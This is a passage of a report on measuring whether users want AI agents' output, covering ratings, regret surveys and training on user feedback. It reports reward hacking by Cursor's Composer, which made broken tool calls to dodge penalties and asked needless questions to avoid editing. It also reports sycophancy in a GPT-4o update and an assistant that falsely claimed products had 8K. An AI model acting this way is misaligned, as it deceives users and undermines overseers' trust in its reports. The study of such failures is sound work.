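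Deletion is a better sign of rejection than change in general. In the data Rahman and colleagues published, 25.0 percent of human lines changed during the study, and 40.7 percent of those changes deleted the line or its whole file. About 10 percent of human lines were thus deleted at their first change, compared with about 7 percent for the supervised agents and 8 percent for Devin. Large pull requests count most in these totals, which also miss lines that someone edited first and deleted later. People also delete code that has served its purpose, such as support for an old file format. There is no sign in these totals that projects threw out agents' code more often than human code.

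Code can remain in a project without being used, so a company can log whether a feature runs to help distinguish code people rely on from code that was merely never removed. Researchers can also test how easy code is to build on by assigning everyone the same follow-up task. *Do AI Agents Write Less Maintainable Code Than Human Developers?* describes an experiment that does this, with participants building on either agent-written or human-written code. Using the same task prevents either version from looking more durable just because nobody needed to change it.

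## User ratings and later regret

Researchers can't tell from a project's history whether the people who use or maintain a piece of work are glad to have it. They have to ask those people, and the answer depends on when they ask.

A rating given as soon as the output arrives measures initial satisfaction, and is partly a prediction of how satisfied the user will be after running the code, sending the letter or following the advice. *Guidance Source Matters* (Narechania, Endert and Sinha, 2025) uses a definition of regret from psychology, in which people feel regret when they compare what they got with something better that another choice might have brought. Someone may give a clumsy translation two stars out of five without regretting it, because no translator was available. A maintainer who merged the 400-line date fix might give it four stars because the crash has stopped, and still regret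 not writing the five-line fix.

People can regret the outcome of a task or regret having delegated it at all. A traveller whose agent booked the wrong night regrets the outcome, but may happily use an agent for the next trip. Someone who asks an agent for a wedding speech may get a good one and still wish they had written it themselves. A better agent would have prevented only the traveller's regret, so survey answers about "regret" in general mix two different problems.

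### Ratings of 563,612 conversations with Claude

On Claude.ai, the website for Anthropic's assistant, users can press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, which sends the conversation to the company. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used these ratings to study conversations in which Claude may have had too much influence over someone. They call such conversations potentially disempowering, and distinguish three kinds of influence:

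- **False beliefs.** Claude confirms or invents something untrue, for example that relatives are secretly watching the user.
- **Value judgements.** The user lets Claude decide what is right or wrong, such as whether a partner is "toxic".
- **Actions.** The user hands over a personal decision, such as the exact wording of a message to an ex-partner.

To find out how common these are, the researchers started with 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. One model screened out purely technical exchanges, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated each remaining conversation's potential for each kind of influence as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also looked for signs that the influence had taken effect. More than 95 percent of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

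The thumbs ratings come from a separate sample of 563,612 conversations between October 2024 and November 2025, with about 43,000 from each month except the last. The measure of approval is

positivity rate = thumbs up ÷ (thumbs up + thumbs down),

and the baseline across the whole sample was 79.8 percent. In the table below, the two middle columns describe the 1.5 million conversations and the last two describe the rated ones.

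| Kind of influence | Severe potential | Signs that it took effect | Approval where potential was moderate or severe | Approval where it took effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | 0.048 percent | Above baseline | Above baseline |
| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | None found | Above baseline | Below baseline |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | 0.018 percent | Above baseline | Below baseline |

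Sharma and colleagues chart the approval rates for these groups but don't give the numbers. The percentages in the third column correspond to roughly 720 and 270 conversations. Since the researchers found no value-judgement cases among 1.5 million conversations, the approval rate for that group is probably based on very few cases.

Users approved of potentially disempowering conversations more than of others, but part of the difference may come from timing. Approval of all conversations rose from 72.8 percent in December 2024 to 83.7 percent in October 2025, and potentially disempowering conversations also became more common, especially after May 2025. A disproportionate share of them therefore came from months when users rated all conversations highly, but the researchers compared them with the average for the whole period. If all of them came from the best-rated months, timing alone would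 put them 3.9 points above that average. The researchers found the same pattern across topics, so a shift in subject matter doesn't explain it.

The fall below the baseline is harder to interpret because of how the researchers identified regret. For actions, their instructions require explicit evidence that the user did something because of Claude and then regretted or resented it, or recognised that it didn't reflect their own judgement. For example, "I sent the email you wrote and it backfired" counts, but "I made a terrible decision last week" doesn't, because nothing links the decision to Claude. Plans don't count either, and the default label in unclear cases is "unknown". For value judgements, the user must have adopted a view from Claude and later disowned it.

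A conversation could therefore enter either group only if the user had already expressed something close to regret. That probably explains why these users pressed thumbs-down, as Sharma and colleagues also say. The rule for false beliefs doesn't require regret. For example, a conversation qualified if the user wrote that Claude had opened their eyes to a conspiracy. So the exception for false beliefs partly reflects the definitions, but it still shows that people can approve of a conversation that misled them.

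No user in this study rated the same conversation twice, so the study can't show how often people change their minds. The raters also chose to give feedback, and Anthropic notes that people are more likely to do so when a conversation was notably helpful or bad. The results have limited relevance to coding agents, because the instructions exclude regret over code that didn't work. They also exclude regret over users' own choices that turned out badly. The remaining regret is mostly about having deferred to Claude.

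### Rating the same purchase twice

An experiment can ask each person before and after they learn what happened. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, did this with a shopping assistant. They argue that a rating on sight reflects the value a user expects, which can be written as

expected value = sum of b(s) × U(s) over all possible situations s,

where b(s) is how likely the user thinks a situation is after talking to the assistant, and U(s) is what the purchase would be worth in it. Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and a suitable one is worth 1 and an unsuitable one −1. If the assistant leaves the shopper 95 percent sure that a set has 8K, its expected value is 0.95 − 0.05, or 0.90. If the set turns out not to have it, its value is −1. An assistant can therefore earn a high rating by giving good advice or by making the shopper confident in bad advice.

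The researchers trained two versions of a small language model, Llama-3-8B. One learned from ratings given at the end of the conversation, and the other from ratings given after the rater saw a simulated result of the purchase. A larger model supplied the training ratings, but the final test used 200 people recruited online, with 10 people using each assistant in each of 10 shopping scenarios.

Each participant received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and a list of products with hidden features. They could ask the assistant about the feature or the price, then chose whether to buy. After rating the service from 1 to 5, buyers learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone then gave a second rating, and buyers decided whether to keep or return the product. Liang and colleagues used those decisions to calculate the regret rate.

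They also scored each choice objectively. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. The score for buying a suitable product was the lowest price among the suitable options divided by the price paid, so paying $1,000 when a suitable option was available for $800 scored 0.8.

| Average result | Assistant trained on immediate ratings | Assistant trained on ratings after the result |
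|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Objective score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64 percent | 23 percent |

A researcher who saw only the first row would have judged the assistants equally good. People who used the assistant trained on immediate ratings would, on average, have done better to buy nothing, and their first rating was not clearly related to how good their choice was. In one example, this training led a model to state that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

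This is stronger evidence than the thumbs data that immediate ratings can mislead, because the same people answered both times and the researchers knew which products were suitable. But the 64 percent isn't an estimate of regret with commercial assistants, since the researchers trained this one to show the effect. The participants also weren't spending their own money, and they learned one clear fact within minutes, whereas an agent's work may take months to cause trouble and the user may not know what caused it. The study couldn't record regret among people whom the assistant had wrongly talked out of a suitable product, because those who bought nothing learned nothing new.

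### Regretting reliance on an AI

People may also regret relying on advice from an AI more than relying on the same advice from a person. Narechania and colleagues tested this with 87 participants, mostly students or graduates with some experience of data analysis. Each had to select 5 to 15 of the 33 columns in an unfamiliar dataset for a report on what drives a company's online sales.

Participants could request up to 10 suggestions, one at a time. The full set always contained seven relevant columns and three irrelevant ones, in random order. Among the groups that received suggestions, only the stated source differed. One group saw the suggestions attributed to an AI model, another to a human expert, and a third to a group of analysts in their organisation. A fourth group saw no source, and a fifth received no suggestions. Each group had 17 or 18 people. Afterwards, participants rated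 how much they had relied on the guidance and how much they regretted doing so, from 1 ("none at all") to 7 ("a lot").

| Stated source | Median requests | Median reliance | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| None given | 5 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Human expert | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Group of analysts | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The quality of the guidance can't explain the difference. Greater reliance might explain some of it, since people who relied more on the guidance had more to regret, but those who saw no source relied on it as much as the AI group and regretted it less. In a regression that controlled for participants' ratings of the guidance on nine qualities, such as relevance and reliability, the AI label added 1.46 points of regret compared with the group of analysts (p = 0.02). The AI group also rated the value the guidance added more highly than the expert and analyst groups did, so their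 regret did not simply reflect dislike of it.

The experiment was small, and none of its five preregistered hypotheses concerned regret. Four people in each guided group never requested a suggestion, so it's unclear what they could have regretted. A second regression, based on how well the guidance met expectations, gave a smaller effect for the AI label (1.06 points, p = 0.08).

Participants answered the questionnaire straight after the task and didn't learn which columns the researchers considered relevant, so their regret was probably about having relied on an AI, not about a bad result. In a survey, an agent could therefore score worse than a colleague who did identical work. A blind comparison avoids this when the question is about quality, but not when it is about regret over delegating to an AI, because respondents have to know that an AI did the work.

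### The regret test

Asking people whether they would endorse their own past behaviour also has a history in recommender systems, the software that chooses what people see on video sites, shops and social media. Early systems often showed whatever a user was most likely to click, which rewarded striking headlines over good articles. A click, like a thumbs-up, records a judgement made before the person has used what they are judging.

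*What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) suggests showing users a summary of the past month's recommendations and how they used them. After some time to reflect, users would rate how happy they were with the month or how well it matched their goals. The paper argues that informed, considered judgements are better than immediate ones, and points out that many people say they watch more television than they would endorse in retrospect. It also reports that technology companies have used versions of this idea under the name "the regret test", and traces the term to a 2018 piece by the product design writer Nir Eyal.

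Eyal's own version is about future regret. In Behavioral Scientist, he says a designer should ask whether people would still do what the product encourages if they knew everything the designer knows. If they would regret it, the designer shouldn't build the feature. In Big Think's *Use the Regret Test to Promote Ethical Behavioral Design*, he recommends asking a representative sample of users this question before launch.

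Stray and colleagues would give people a record of what happened, while Eyal would tell them what the designer already knows. A user judging an agent's work needs both. The user will find out over time whether the date fix stops the crash, but may never learn that the agent also rewrote two neighbouring functions unless someone tells them.

### Running a regret survey

A company could adapt the test to its agents in five steps.

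1. **Sample tasks at random.** Draw them from everything users asked the agent to do, including work they abandoned or deleted. Sampling only finished tasks would leave out many of the likeliest regrets. Sampling users instead of tasks would give someone with two tasks the same weight as someone with 200.
2. **Fix the delay.** Ask about every task after the same period, such as 30 days. If some users answer after a week and others after six months, a difference between two agents may only reflect the delay. To study how regret changes with time, assign tasks to different delays at random.
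3. **Show the original request and the output.** People forget what they asked for, and may judge the work against what they need now. The output should appear as the agent delivered it, with any later edits marked.
4. **Ask two questions.** "Would you ask for this again?" is about the decision to request the work. "Would you have it removed?" is about the work itself, and should assume that removal costs nothing.
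5. **Record whether the person used the output.** Logs are better than memory here, though they may not cover a document that someone printed or forwarded.

The two answers have to be read together:

| Ask again? | Have it removed? | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The user still wants the work |
| Yes | Yes | The work has served its purpose, or the request was sensible but the output was poor |
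| No | No | The result is acceptable, but the user regrets the effort or the delegation |
| No | Yes | The user regrets the whole task |

Two of these rows still cover more than one case. To separate the cases, the company can ask anyone who answers "no" to the first question or "yes" to the second what they would have preferred: a better result from the agent, doing the task themselves, giving it to another person, or leaving it undone. The first choice indicates regret about the outcome, either of the next two indicates regret about delegating to the agent, and the last indicates that the request itself was a mistake. The company also has to decide in advance which answers count as regret, because a finished one-off script shouldn't count.

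Whether people used the output affects how to interpret their regret, because those who never opened it are judging something different. Suppose 300 people answer and 36 of them, or 12 percent, regret the task. The rate could be 8 percent among the 200 who used the output (16 people) and 20 percent among the 100 who didn't (20 people). Many of those 20 regrets may be about wasted time or a need that had passed, which better output wouldn't fix.

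### People who don't answer

Suppose the company had asked 1,000 people to get those 300 answers. Nobody knows what the other 700 think. If none of them regrets the task, the true rate is 36 ÷ 1,000, or 3.6 percent. If they all do, it is 736 ÷ 1,000, or 73.6 percent. In general,

lowest possible rate = response rate × regret among those who answer,

highest possible rate = lowest possible rate + share who don't answer.

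The gap between the lowest and highest possible rates always equals the share of people who don't answer the survey, here 70 percentage points. Sending the survey to 100,000 people wouldn't narrow the gap if 70 percent still didn't answer.

The 12 percent figure could be too high, because annoyed users may be more likely to answer, or too low, because the most disappointed users may have stopped using the product and no longer read its emails. Evaluators usually report the figure anyway and assume that people who didn't answer resemble those who did.

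A better approach is to draw a random sample of the people who didn't answer and try much harder to reach them, for example by phone or with a payment. If 5 percent of this group regret the task, the estimate is

0.30 × 12 percent + 0.70 × 5 percent = 3.6 + 3.5 = 7.1 percent.

With 100 people in the follow-up, sampling error adds about three points either way, but the estimate is still far more informative than a 70-point range.

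The calculation assumes that everyone in the follow-up sample answers. If only 60 of the 100 answer, and three of them regret the task, the rate among the silent people could be anywhere from 3 to 43 percent, which puts the overall rate between 5.7 and 33.7 percent. Following up persistently with 100 people is therefore better than sending another email to 700.

By the same arithmetic, thumbs ratings reveal little about users in general. If 1 percent of conversations received a rating and 79.8 percent of those ratings were positive, users could have liked anywhere from 0.8 to 99.8 percent of all conversations. Changes in the ratings may still be informative, but only if the same sorts of people keep rating the same sorts of conversations.

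### Hindsight, luck and harm that nobody notices

Even if every user answers, hindsight bias can distort what they report. People who know how something turned out tend to believe they could have predicted it. A user whose agent chose a software library that its developers later abandoned may insist that the warning signs were obvious. To check for this, the company can ask some users on delivery how confident they are that they will still want the work in a month. If a user was 90 percent confident then but now claims to have had doubts all along, the later account is unreliable, though the user's wish to remove the library may still be genuine.

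Users can regret good work because of bad luck. If the library was the most reliable choice available at the time, the agent did well and the user was unlucky. Good luck can also hide poor work, as when an agent leaves a clause out of a contract and no dispute arises. To help separate luck from quality, experts who don't know the outcomes could review a mix of regretted and unregretted tasks, judging each only on what was knowable at delivery. This would show how many regrets follow from a fault that was visible at the time.

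Luck matters less when agents are compared over many tasks. If a company randomly assigns similar tasks to two agents, bad luck should affect both about equally, so a clear difference in regret probably comes from the agents. A handful of dramatic failures, or one user's account of a failure, is too little evidence to rank them.

Harm that the user never notices is harder to measure because it produces no regret. In Sharma and colleagues' study, most people who had adopted false beliefs kept believing them. Those who do recognise a mistake may not return to the conversation to say so, so the researchers treat their figures as minimums. Users can also misjudge drawbacks that affect them directly. For example, developers are sometimes wrong about whether an AI tool made them faster.

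A survey can reveal some of this hidden harm by asking users twice whether they regret the task. Users first answer from their own experience. A reviewer then checks the output, for example by running new tests or comparing a summary with its source, and users answer again after seeing the findings. If 7 percent regret the task at first and 12 percent do after the review, the extra five points are regret that users would have felt earlier had they known what was in the work.

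The second answer comes closer to the definition of wanted output, which requires the person to know what the work contains. But it also depends on how the reviewer presents the findings, since a long list of trivial faults could make anyone uneasy. Reviewers should therefore describe each fault's practical effect and examine some human work the same way. They may also miss faults, so even this higher figure may be too low.

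## What happens when models are trained on these signals

A company that records which edits users keep, undo or complain about can also use those records to train its model, usually with reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model responds to many requests, a program gives each response a score called a reward, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more common. This changes the mix of work the model produces, so a signal that used to track whether users wanted the output may stop doing so.

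Suppose users keep 90 percent of good edits, 80 percent of edits with a hidden fault and 10 percent of edits with an obvious fault. These invented figures describe 100 edits by an agent before and after a company trains it to make edits that users keep:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Good edits | 60 | 60 |
| Edits with a hidden fault | 10 | 40 |
| Edits with an obvious fault | 30 | 0 |
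| Edits users keep | 65 | 86 |
| Share of kept edits that are good | 83 percent | 63 percent |

Users keep 21 more edits, but there are no more good edits than before. Users judge edits exactly as they did before, but they were always poor at spotting hidden faults, and more edits now have them. A real model might also learn to make more good edits, and the retention rate alone can't show whether it rose because more edits are good or because more have faults that users miss. This is an example of Goodhart's law: a measure that becomes a target tends to stop being a good measure.

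### Training Composer on live users

Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, partly on users' responses. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) explains that developers mostly train such models in simulated projects, where the computer is much easier to simulate than the person giving instructions. Models can simulate users, but they make mistakes. For example, Kim and colleagues' simulator asked for work the real user hadn't requested.

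Each cycle of Cursor's live training has four steps:

1. Cursor releases a version of the model and collects billions of tokens (short units of text) from users' sessions with it.
2. The company converts users' responses into rewards.
3. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make well-rewarded responses more likely.
4. The company runs the new version on its tests, including a private benchmark called CursorBench, and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse.

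Each training cycle takes about five hours, so users may get several new versions in a day. Because the cycles are short, the rewards are based on feedback about the version Cursor is training rather than an older one that behaved differently. User feedback is noisy, so each cycle needs a lot of it.

In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, this training increased the persistence of agent edits in the codebase by 2.28 percent and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13 percent. Responses also arrived 10.3 percent sooner, which may have made users less irritable. Cursor doesn't give the number of users or the margins of error. Edit persistence and dissatisfied follow-ups are probably close to what the training rewarded, so the gains on them are weak evidence that users got better work.

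### Two ways to avoid a bad reward

Cursor's Composer model has to call tools to read files or run commands. Cursor originally discarded any training example in which the model had called a tool incorrectly. The model then learned to make broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never earn a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as failures. SWE-chat has a similar gap in measurement because it leaves out sessions that users abandoned without a commit.

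In the other failure, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it didn't write. This was harder to spot because Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is ambiguous. The reward function never gave the model a reason to stop asking, and the share of responses containing edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward.

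Cursor's reward function isn't public, but a simple illustration shows how this can happen. Suppose an edit earns +1 if the user keeps it and −1 if the user undoes it, while a question earns 0. If the model expects the user to keep an edit with probability p, the edit's expected reward is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1.

The value of 2p − 1 is negative when p is below 0.5, so the model does better by asking if questions carry no penalty. If each question carries a penalty of 0.4, the model asks only when 2p − 1 is below −0.4, or p is below 0.3. With a penalty of c, it asks when p is below (1 − c) ÷ 2.

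Suppose 100 requests arrive. For 40 of them, the chance that the user would keep an immediate edit is 90 percent. For another 30 the chance is 40 percent, and for the last 30 it is 20 percent.

| First response | Always edits | Questions are free | Questions cost 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| Edits made | 100 | 40 | 70 |
| Edits kept | 54 | 36 | 48 |
| Share of edits kept | 54 percent | 90 percent | 69 percent |

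Not penalizing an agent for asking questions produces the highest retention rate but the fewest kept edits. The rise in persistence that Cursor reports is therefore hard to interpret, because its three published results don't include how often the agent made an edit.

A fixed penalty for asking is still the same whether the question is useful or pointless. Suppose p is 0.4, so that editing at once is worth −0.2, and the penalty for asking is 0.4. If the user's answer would raise p to 0.9, asking and then editing is worth 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. If the answer would change nothing, asking and then editing is worth −0.2 − 0.4 = −0.6. A reward that covers the whole conversation, including the final edit, would encourage the first question and discourage the second.

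Sometimes a company wants the model to show nothing when a suggestion is unlikely to be accepted. Cursor's simplified rule for Tab gives a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the probability of acceptance, the expected reward for a suggestion is p − 0.25, so showing one is better than showing nothing only when p is above 25 percent. Showing nothing does little harm when the programmer hasn't asked for a suggestion, but someone who has asked an agent to fix a bug still needs the fix.

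### What real users can expose

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more ways to exploit its reward, since it can take advantage of any flaw in how the company collects or processes responses. But they argue that cheating is also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, whereas real users who are trying to finish something will object, which helps the company find the flaw. They add that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition.

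That last condition is in doubt. Cursor's own example only partly supports the argument, because the company credits monitoring of edit rates, rather than complaints, with catching the excess questions. Developers can also notice problems during simulated training. Cursor trained Composer 2 in simulated sessions, and *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes staff watching for unexpected behaviour during training. They saw the model start to leave long chains of reasoning in code comments, or to use no tool but the terminal, and they sometimes added rewards to correct such habits.

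Training on live user feedback can penalise a fault only if users notice it soon. Composer typically receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Users will probably notice a broken button in that time, but probably not a security weakness. Live training would also have rewarded Codex's ineffective fix for wavesurfer.js, because the project's owner merged it within minutes. A simulation could have penalised the fix by timing the program, so simulated rewards may be more reliable for hidden faults.

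Cursor expects feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. Judging the finished result should help with faults that appear only when the parts are put together, but it won't help with faults that take months to appear or with ratings that users would later reverse.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

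In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces this partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

The ratings were one of several signals. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It calls this an early assessment, and doesn't report retraining the model without the ratings to see how much they contributed.

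The update passed most of the checks before release:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good, but none tracked sycophancy |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off |

OpenAI released the update because users in the A/B test had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. Its A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, preferences between two answers, and how much people use the model. A model that has learned to get thumbs-ups should do well on such a test whether or not its answers have improved, so the test provided little independent evidence that they had. The experts, who were judging something other than these measures, assessed the update more accurately.

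OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear, and on Monday the company began restoring the earlier version. The episode supports Cursor's claim that real use exposes bad behaviour quickly, at least when it is conspicuous. It also shows that a small group of users can try the same model without raising an alarm.

OpenAI has since said it will block a release over poor behaviour even when A/B results look good, and will test specifically for sycophancy.

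### Targets for people

People also change their behavior to meet targets. A programmer whose manager wants a high acceptance rate can accept every suggestion and delete the bad ones afterwards. One whose manager wants more AI-written code can have an agent write lines that would be quicker to type by hand. Both practices increase recorded AI use without producing more wanted work.

In *The Pulse*, Gergely quotes a Microsoft engineer whose company uses dashboards to track token use and the percentage of code that AI writes. To avoid appearing to use too little AI, the engineer asks an agent to prototype features they don't plan to build, prompts it a few more times, and throws the result away. The engineer also uses the agent for work that would be much faster to do by hand. Discarded code from such sessions is not evidence about the agent's quality, because nobody wanted the features.

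Meta set a target for 65 percent of engineers in one division to write more than 75 percent of their code with AI in the first half of 2026, according to People Matters, a human-resources publication. *Meta宣布调整AI绩效考核标准，“刷Token”行为被明确否定* reports that Meta had changed course by September, telling engineers in a memo that it would not judge their impact by token counts or AI adoption dashboards. Agents were by then assisting with 93 percent of code changes, but the memo said adoption was not itself the goal.

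These accounts don't show how common such behaviour is, but *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) measured it at a Chinese medical-device company that required about 5,000 employees to send its AI assistant at least 200 queries a month. Employees who repeatedly fell short faced a fine of about 2 percent of their monthly pay. The researchers had the text of every query and found that 31 percent were exact repeats or unrelated to work, and that 12 percent of active users sent exactly 200. The requirement also introduced many employees to the tool, which fewer than 15 percent had tried before.

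The company later halved the target, and its branches adopted the change at different times, so the researchers could compare employees under the new target with those still under the old one. The lower target cut monthly queries by 30 percent, and repeated or off-task queries made up about 90 percent of the fall. Useful queries barely changed, while monthly sales per salesperson rose by 7 percent. A manager who saw only the query count would have mistaken the fall for a loss. The branches weren't assigned at random, although their sales had followed similar trends before the change. The study covers queries to a chat assistant, so its percentages don't carry over to acceptance rates or AI-written code.

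Employees may game a replacement measure too. The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks* reports that Amazon now tracks "normalized deployments", meaning useful AI-generated code. That will be harder to inflate than token counts, provided someone checks what counts as useful. Shopify kept its usage figures but stopped calling them a leaderboard, and its head of engineering talks to the heaviest users about what they are building.

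### Keeping some signals out of training

A company that trains on user responses needs at least one measure of whether output was wanted that it never uses as a reward. For example, it might train on whether users keep edits and what they write next, and hold out a regret survey and the share of code that survives after 90 days. If users keep more edits over several months while the held-out measures stay flat, the model may only be learning to make its edits look better. The held-out measure should capture something different from the reward, because a second count of thumbs-ups, for instance, would have the same flaws as the first.

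Choosing between versions is also a form of optimisation. Suppose a company has 20 versions of equal quality and scores each on a held-out review with a random error of about 2 percentage points (one standard deviation). The best score will be nearly 4 points too high on average, because the company picked the luckiest version. The company should score the chosen version again on fresh tasks before reporting a figure.

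Monitoring how often the agent acts would catch both of the Composer failures. For every 100 requests, Cursor can count edits, edits that users keep, questions, broken tool calls and responses that end without a result. In the question-or-edit example, kept edits per 100 requests fall from 54 to 36 while the retention rate rises to 90 percent. A fall in edits isn't always bad, since some requests need only an answer. Cursor has separate tests for this, including one with questions that should not lead to an edit and another with ambiguous requests.

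Neither method reveals a fault that users and automated checks both miss, so people also need to review a random sample of the work. Every month or so, reviewers could compare the current model with a fixed older version on the same requests, without knowing which is which. The sample should include questions and failed attempts as well as edits, and reviewers need time to run the code and look for hidden faults. A model that changes every five hours goes through more than 100 versions between monthly reviews, so the company should store past versions so it can trace when a problem began. It should also decide beforehand which findings would stop a release. OpenAI's testers had noticed something wrong with GPT-4o, but the company had no rule that gave their doubts more weight than a good A/B result.

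## Designing a field study that combines the signals

Suppose a company wants to know how much of its coding agent's output people there want. Its records hold most of the signals described so far. The company can trace every signal back to the original request, then use a small set of careful judgements to check the larger counts. Averaging the signals would give a number with no clear meaning, because each covers a different part of the work.

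### The procedure in order

1. Fix the definition before collecting data. The company might count an output as wanted if, 30 days after delivery, the person who maintains the code would rather keep it than have a colleague redo the task.
2. Log every request, including those that users abandon. Each request needs a number that follows it into the commit, the pull request and any revert.
3. Choose the unit and the time window. If a user needs four attempts to get one change, the company has to decide whether to count four requests or one. Counting the task once and recording the attempts separately keeps the result from depending on how users phrase their requests. Every task also needs the same follow-up, so the company must stop adding tasks early enough for the last merge to have its full 30 days.
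4. Collect a human baseline in the same projects, on similar tasks. Projects differ in how quickly they deal with pull requests as well as in how often they reject them. Russo found that about two-fifths of the variation in the time to resolve a pull request lies between projects.
5. Have maintainers judge a random sample of all requests blind, as METR's reviewers did with patches.
6. Report each signal with its denominator, and cluster the errors by project.

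### A ledger for 1,000 requests

Suppose the company logs 1,000 requests. The agent's work passes the tests on 850 of them, maintainers merge 600 of those 850, and someone reverts 15 of the merges within 30 days.

| Stage | Requests | Share of the previous stage (percent) | Share of all requests (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made by users | 1,000 | | 100 |
| Passed the tests | 850 | 85.0 | 85.0 |
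| Merged | 600 | 70.6 | 60.0 |
| Not reverted within 30 days | 585 | 97.5 | 58.5 |

The 585 changes that remain support three different percentages, and each answers its own question:

- They are 97.5 percent of merges. This answers a maintainer who asks how often an accepted change stays in the project.
- They are 68.8 percent of passes. This answers a researcher who asks how far a test result predicts that a project will take the work and keep it.
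- They are 58.5 percent of requests. This answers a manager who asks how often a request to the agent leads to a lasting change.

An agent can score better on one of these measures and worse on another. If a second agent also received 1,000 requests, and maintainers merged 400 of its changes and reverted four, 99 percent of its merges would remain, but only 39.6 percent of its requests would have led to a lasting change.

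The ledger doesn't show how many of the 585 changes have hidden faults, or how many of the other 415 requests still produced something useful. The company needs the judged sample to estimate both.

Cursor publishes part of such a ledger for agents that people ran on its servers in June 2026. As conversations got longer, they were more likely to open a pull request, but the share of those pull requests that merged fell from 67 to 59 percent. Longer conversations were still more likely to lead to a merged pull request, so the share that opened a pull request must have risen by more than 14 percent (67 ÷ 59 ≈ 1.14). A company that looked only at the merge rate would conclude that long conversations go worse.

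The choice of stage matters just as much when estimating how much AI adds. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* uses data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers to estimate the effects of successive types of AI tools. By the time developers had adopted autonomous agents, the cumulative gain was 180 percent in commits, but only 50 percent in the number of projects and 30 percent at a later stage, so finished software increased much less than commits did.

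### Correcting a proxy with the judged sample

Reviewers can judge perhaps a few hundred outputs, while the logs cover every output. The judged sample shows how often a logged signal is wrong, and the company can use those error rates to correct the total calculated from the logs.

Take a simple proxy, whether the user kept the output at the end of the session. Two figures describe its errors:

- Sensitivity is the share of wanted outputs that the proxy counts as wanted. Here, it is the share of wanted outputs that users kept.
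- Specificity is the share of unwanted outputs that the proxy counts as unwanted. Here, it is the share of unwanted outputs that users discarded.

The correction for METR's inconsistent reviewers works here too, with 1 − specificity as the rate at which users keep unwanted outputs:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose users kept 80 percent of outputs, and the judged sample gives a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.40. The wanted share is then

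(0.80 + 0.40 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.40 − 1) = 0.20 ÷ 0.35 ≈ 57 percent.

With 700 outputs, the figures work out as follows:

| | Users kept | Users discarded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted | 380 | 20 | 400 |
| Unwanted | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| Total | 560 | 140 | 700 |

The proxy overstates the wanted share by 23 percentage points because users kept 180 outputs that reviewers would have rejected. This comparison treats reviewers' judgments as correct, so any errors they make carry over into the result.

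The correction is unreliable when the proxy is poor. If users keep wanted and unwanted outputs equally often, sensitivity and specificity add up to 1 and the formula divides by zero. The closer the sum is to 1, the more the formula magnifies errors in its inputs. If the sample contains 100 unwanted outputs, a specificity estimate of 0.40 has a 95 percent interval of about 0.30 to 0.50. Across that interval, the estimated wanted share ranges from 40 to 67 percent.

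The formula also fails when the error rates were measured on different work from the work being evaluated. Suppose a new version of the agent produces the same share of wanted output, 57 percent, but its faults are harder to spot, so specificity falls from 0.40 to 0.25. Users would now keep about 86 percent of outputs. A company that still used the old specificity would calculate a wanted share of 76 percent and report a large improvement when there was none. Sometimes the mismatch is obvious because the formula gives an impossible answer. With the original error rates, a retention rate of 55 percent would imply a wanted share of −14 percent.

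When the judged sample is drawn at random from the outputs being measured, weighting the reviewers' judgments by the share of outputs users kept and discarded gives a steadier estimate, because it avoids dividing by a small number. In the table, reviewers want 68 percent of the outputs that users kept and 14 percent of those they discarded. Users kept 80 percent of all outputs, so the estimate is 0.80 × 68 + 0.20 × 14, or 57 percent again. Sensitivity and specificity are more useful for applying the error rates to a later month, when the share of wanted output may have changed but users' ability to spot faults has not.

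### Predicting satisfaction from a few ratings

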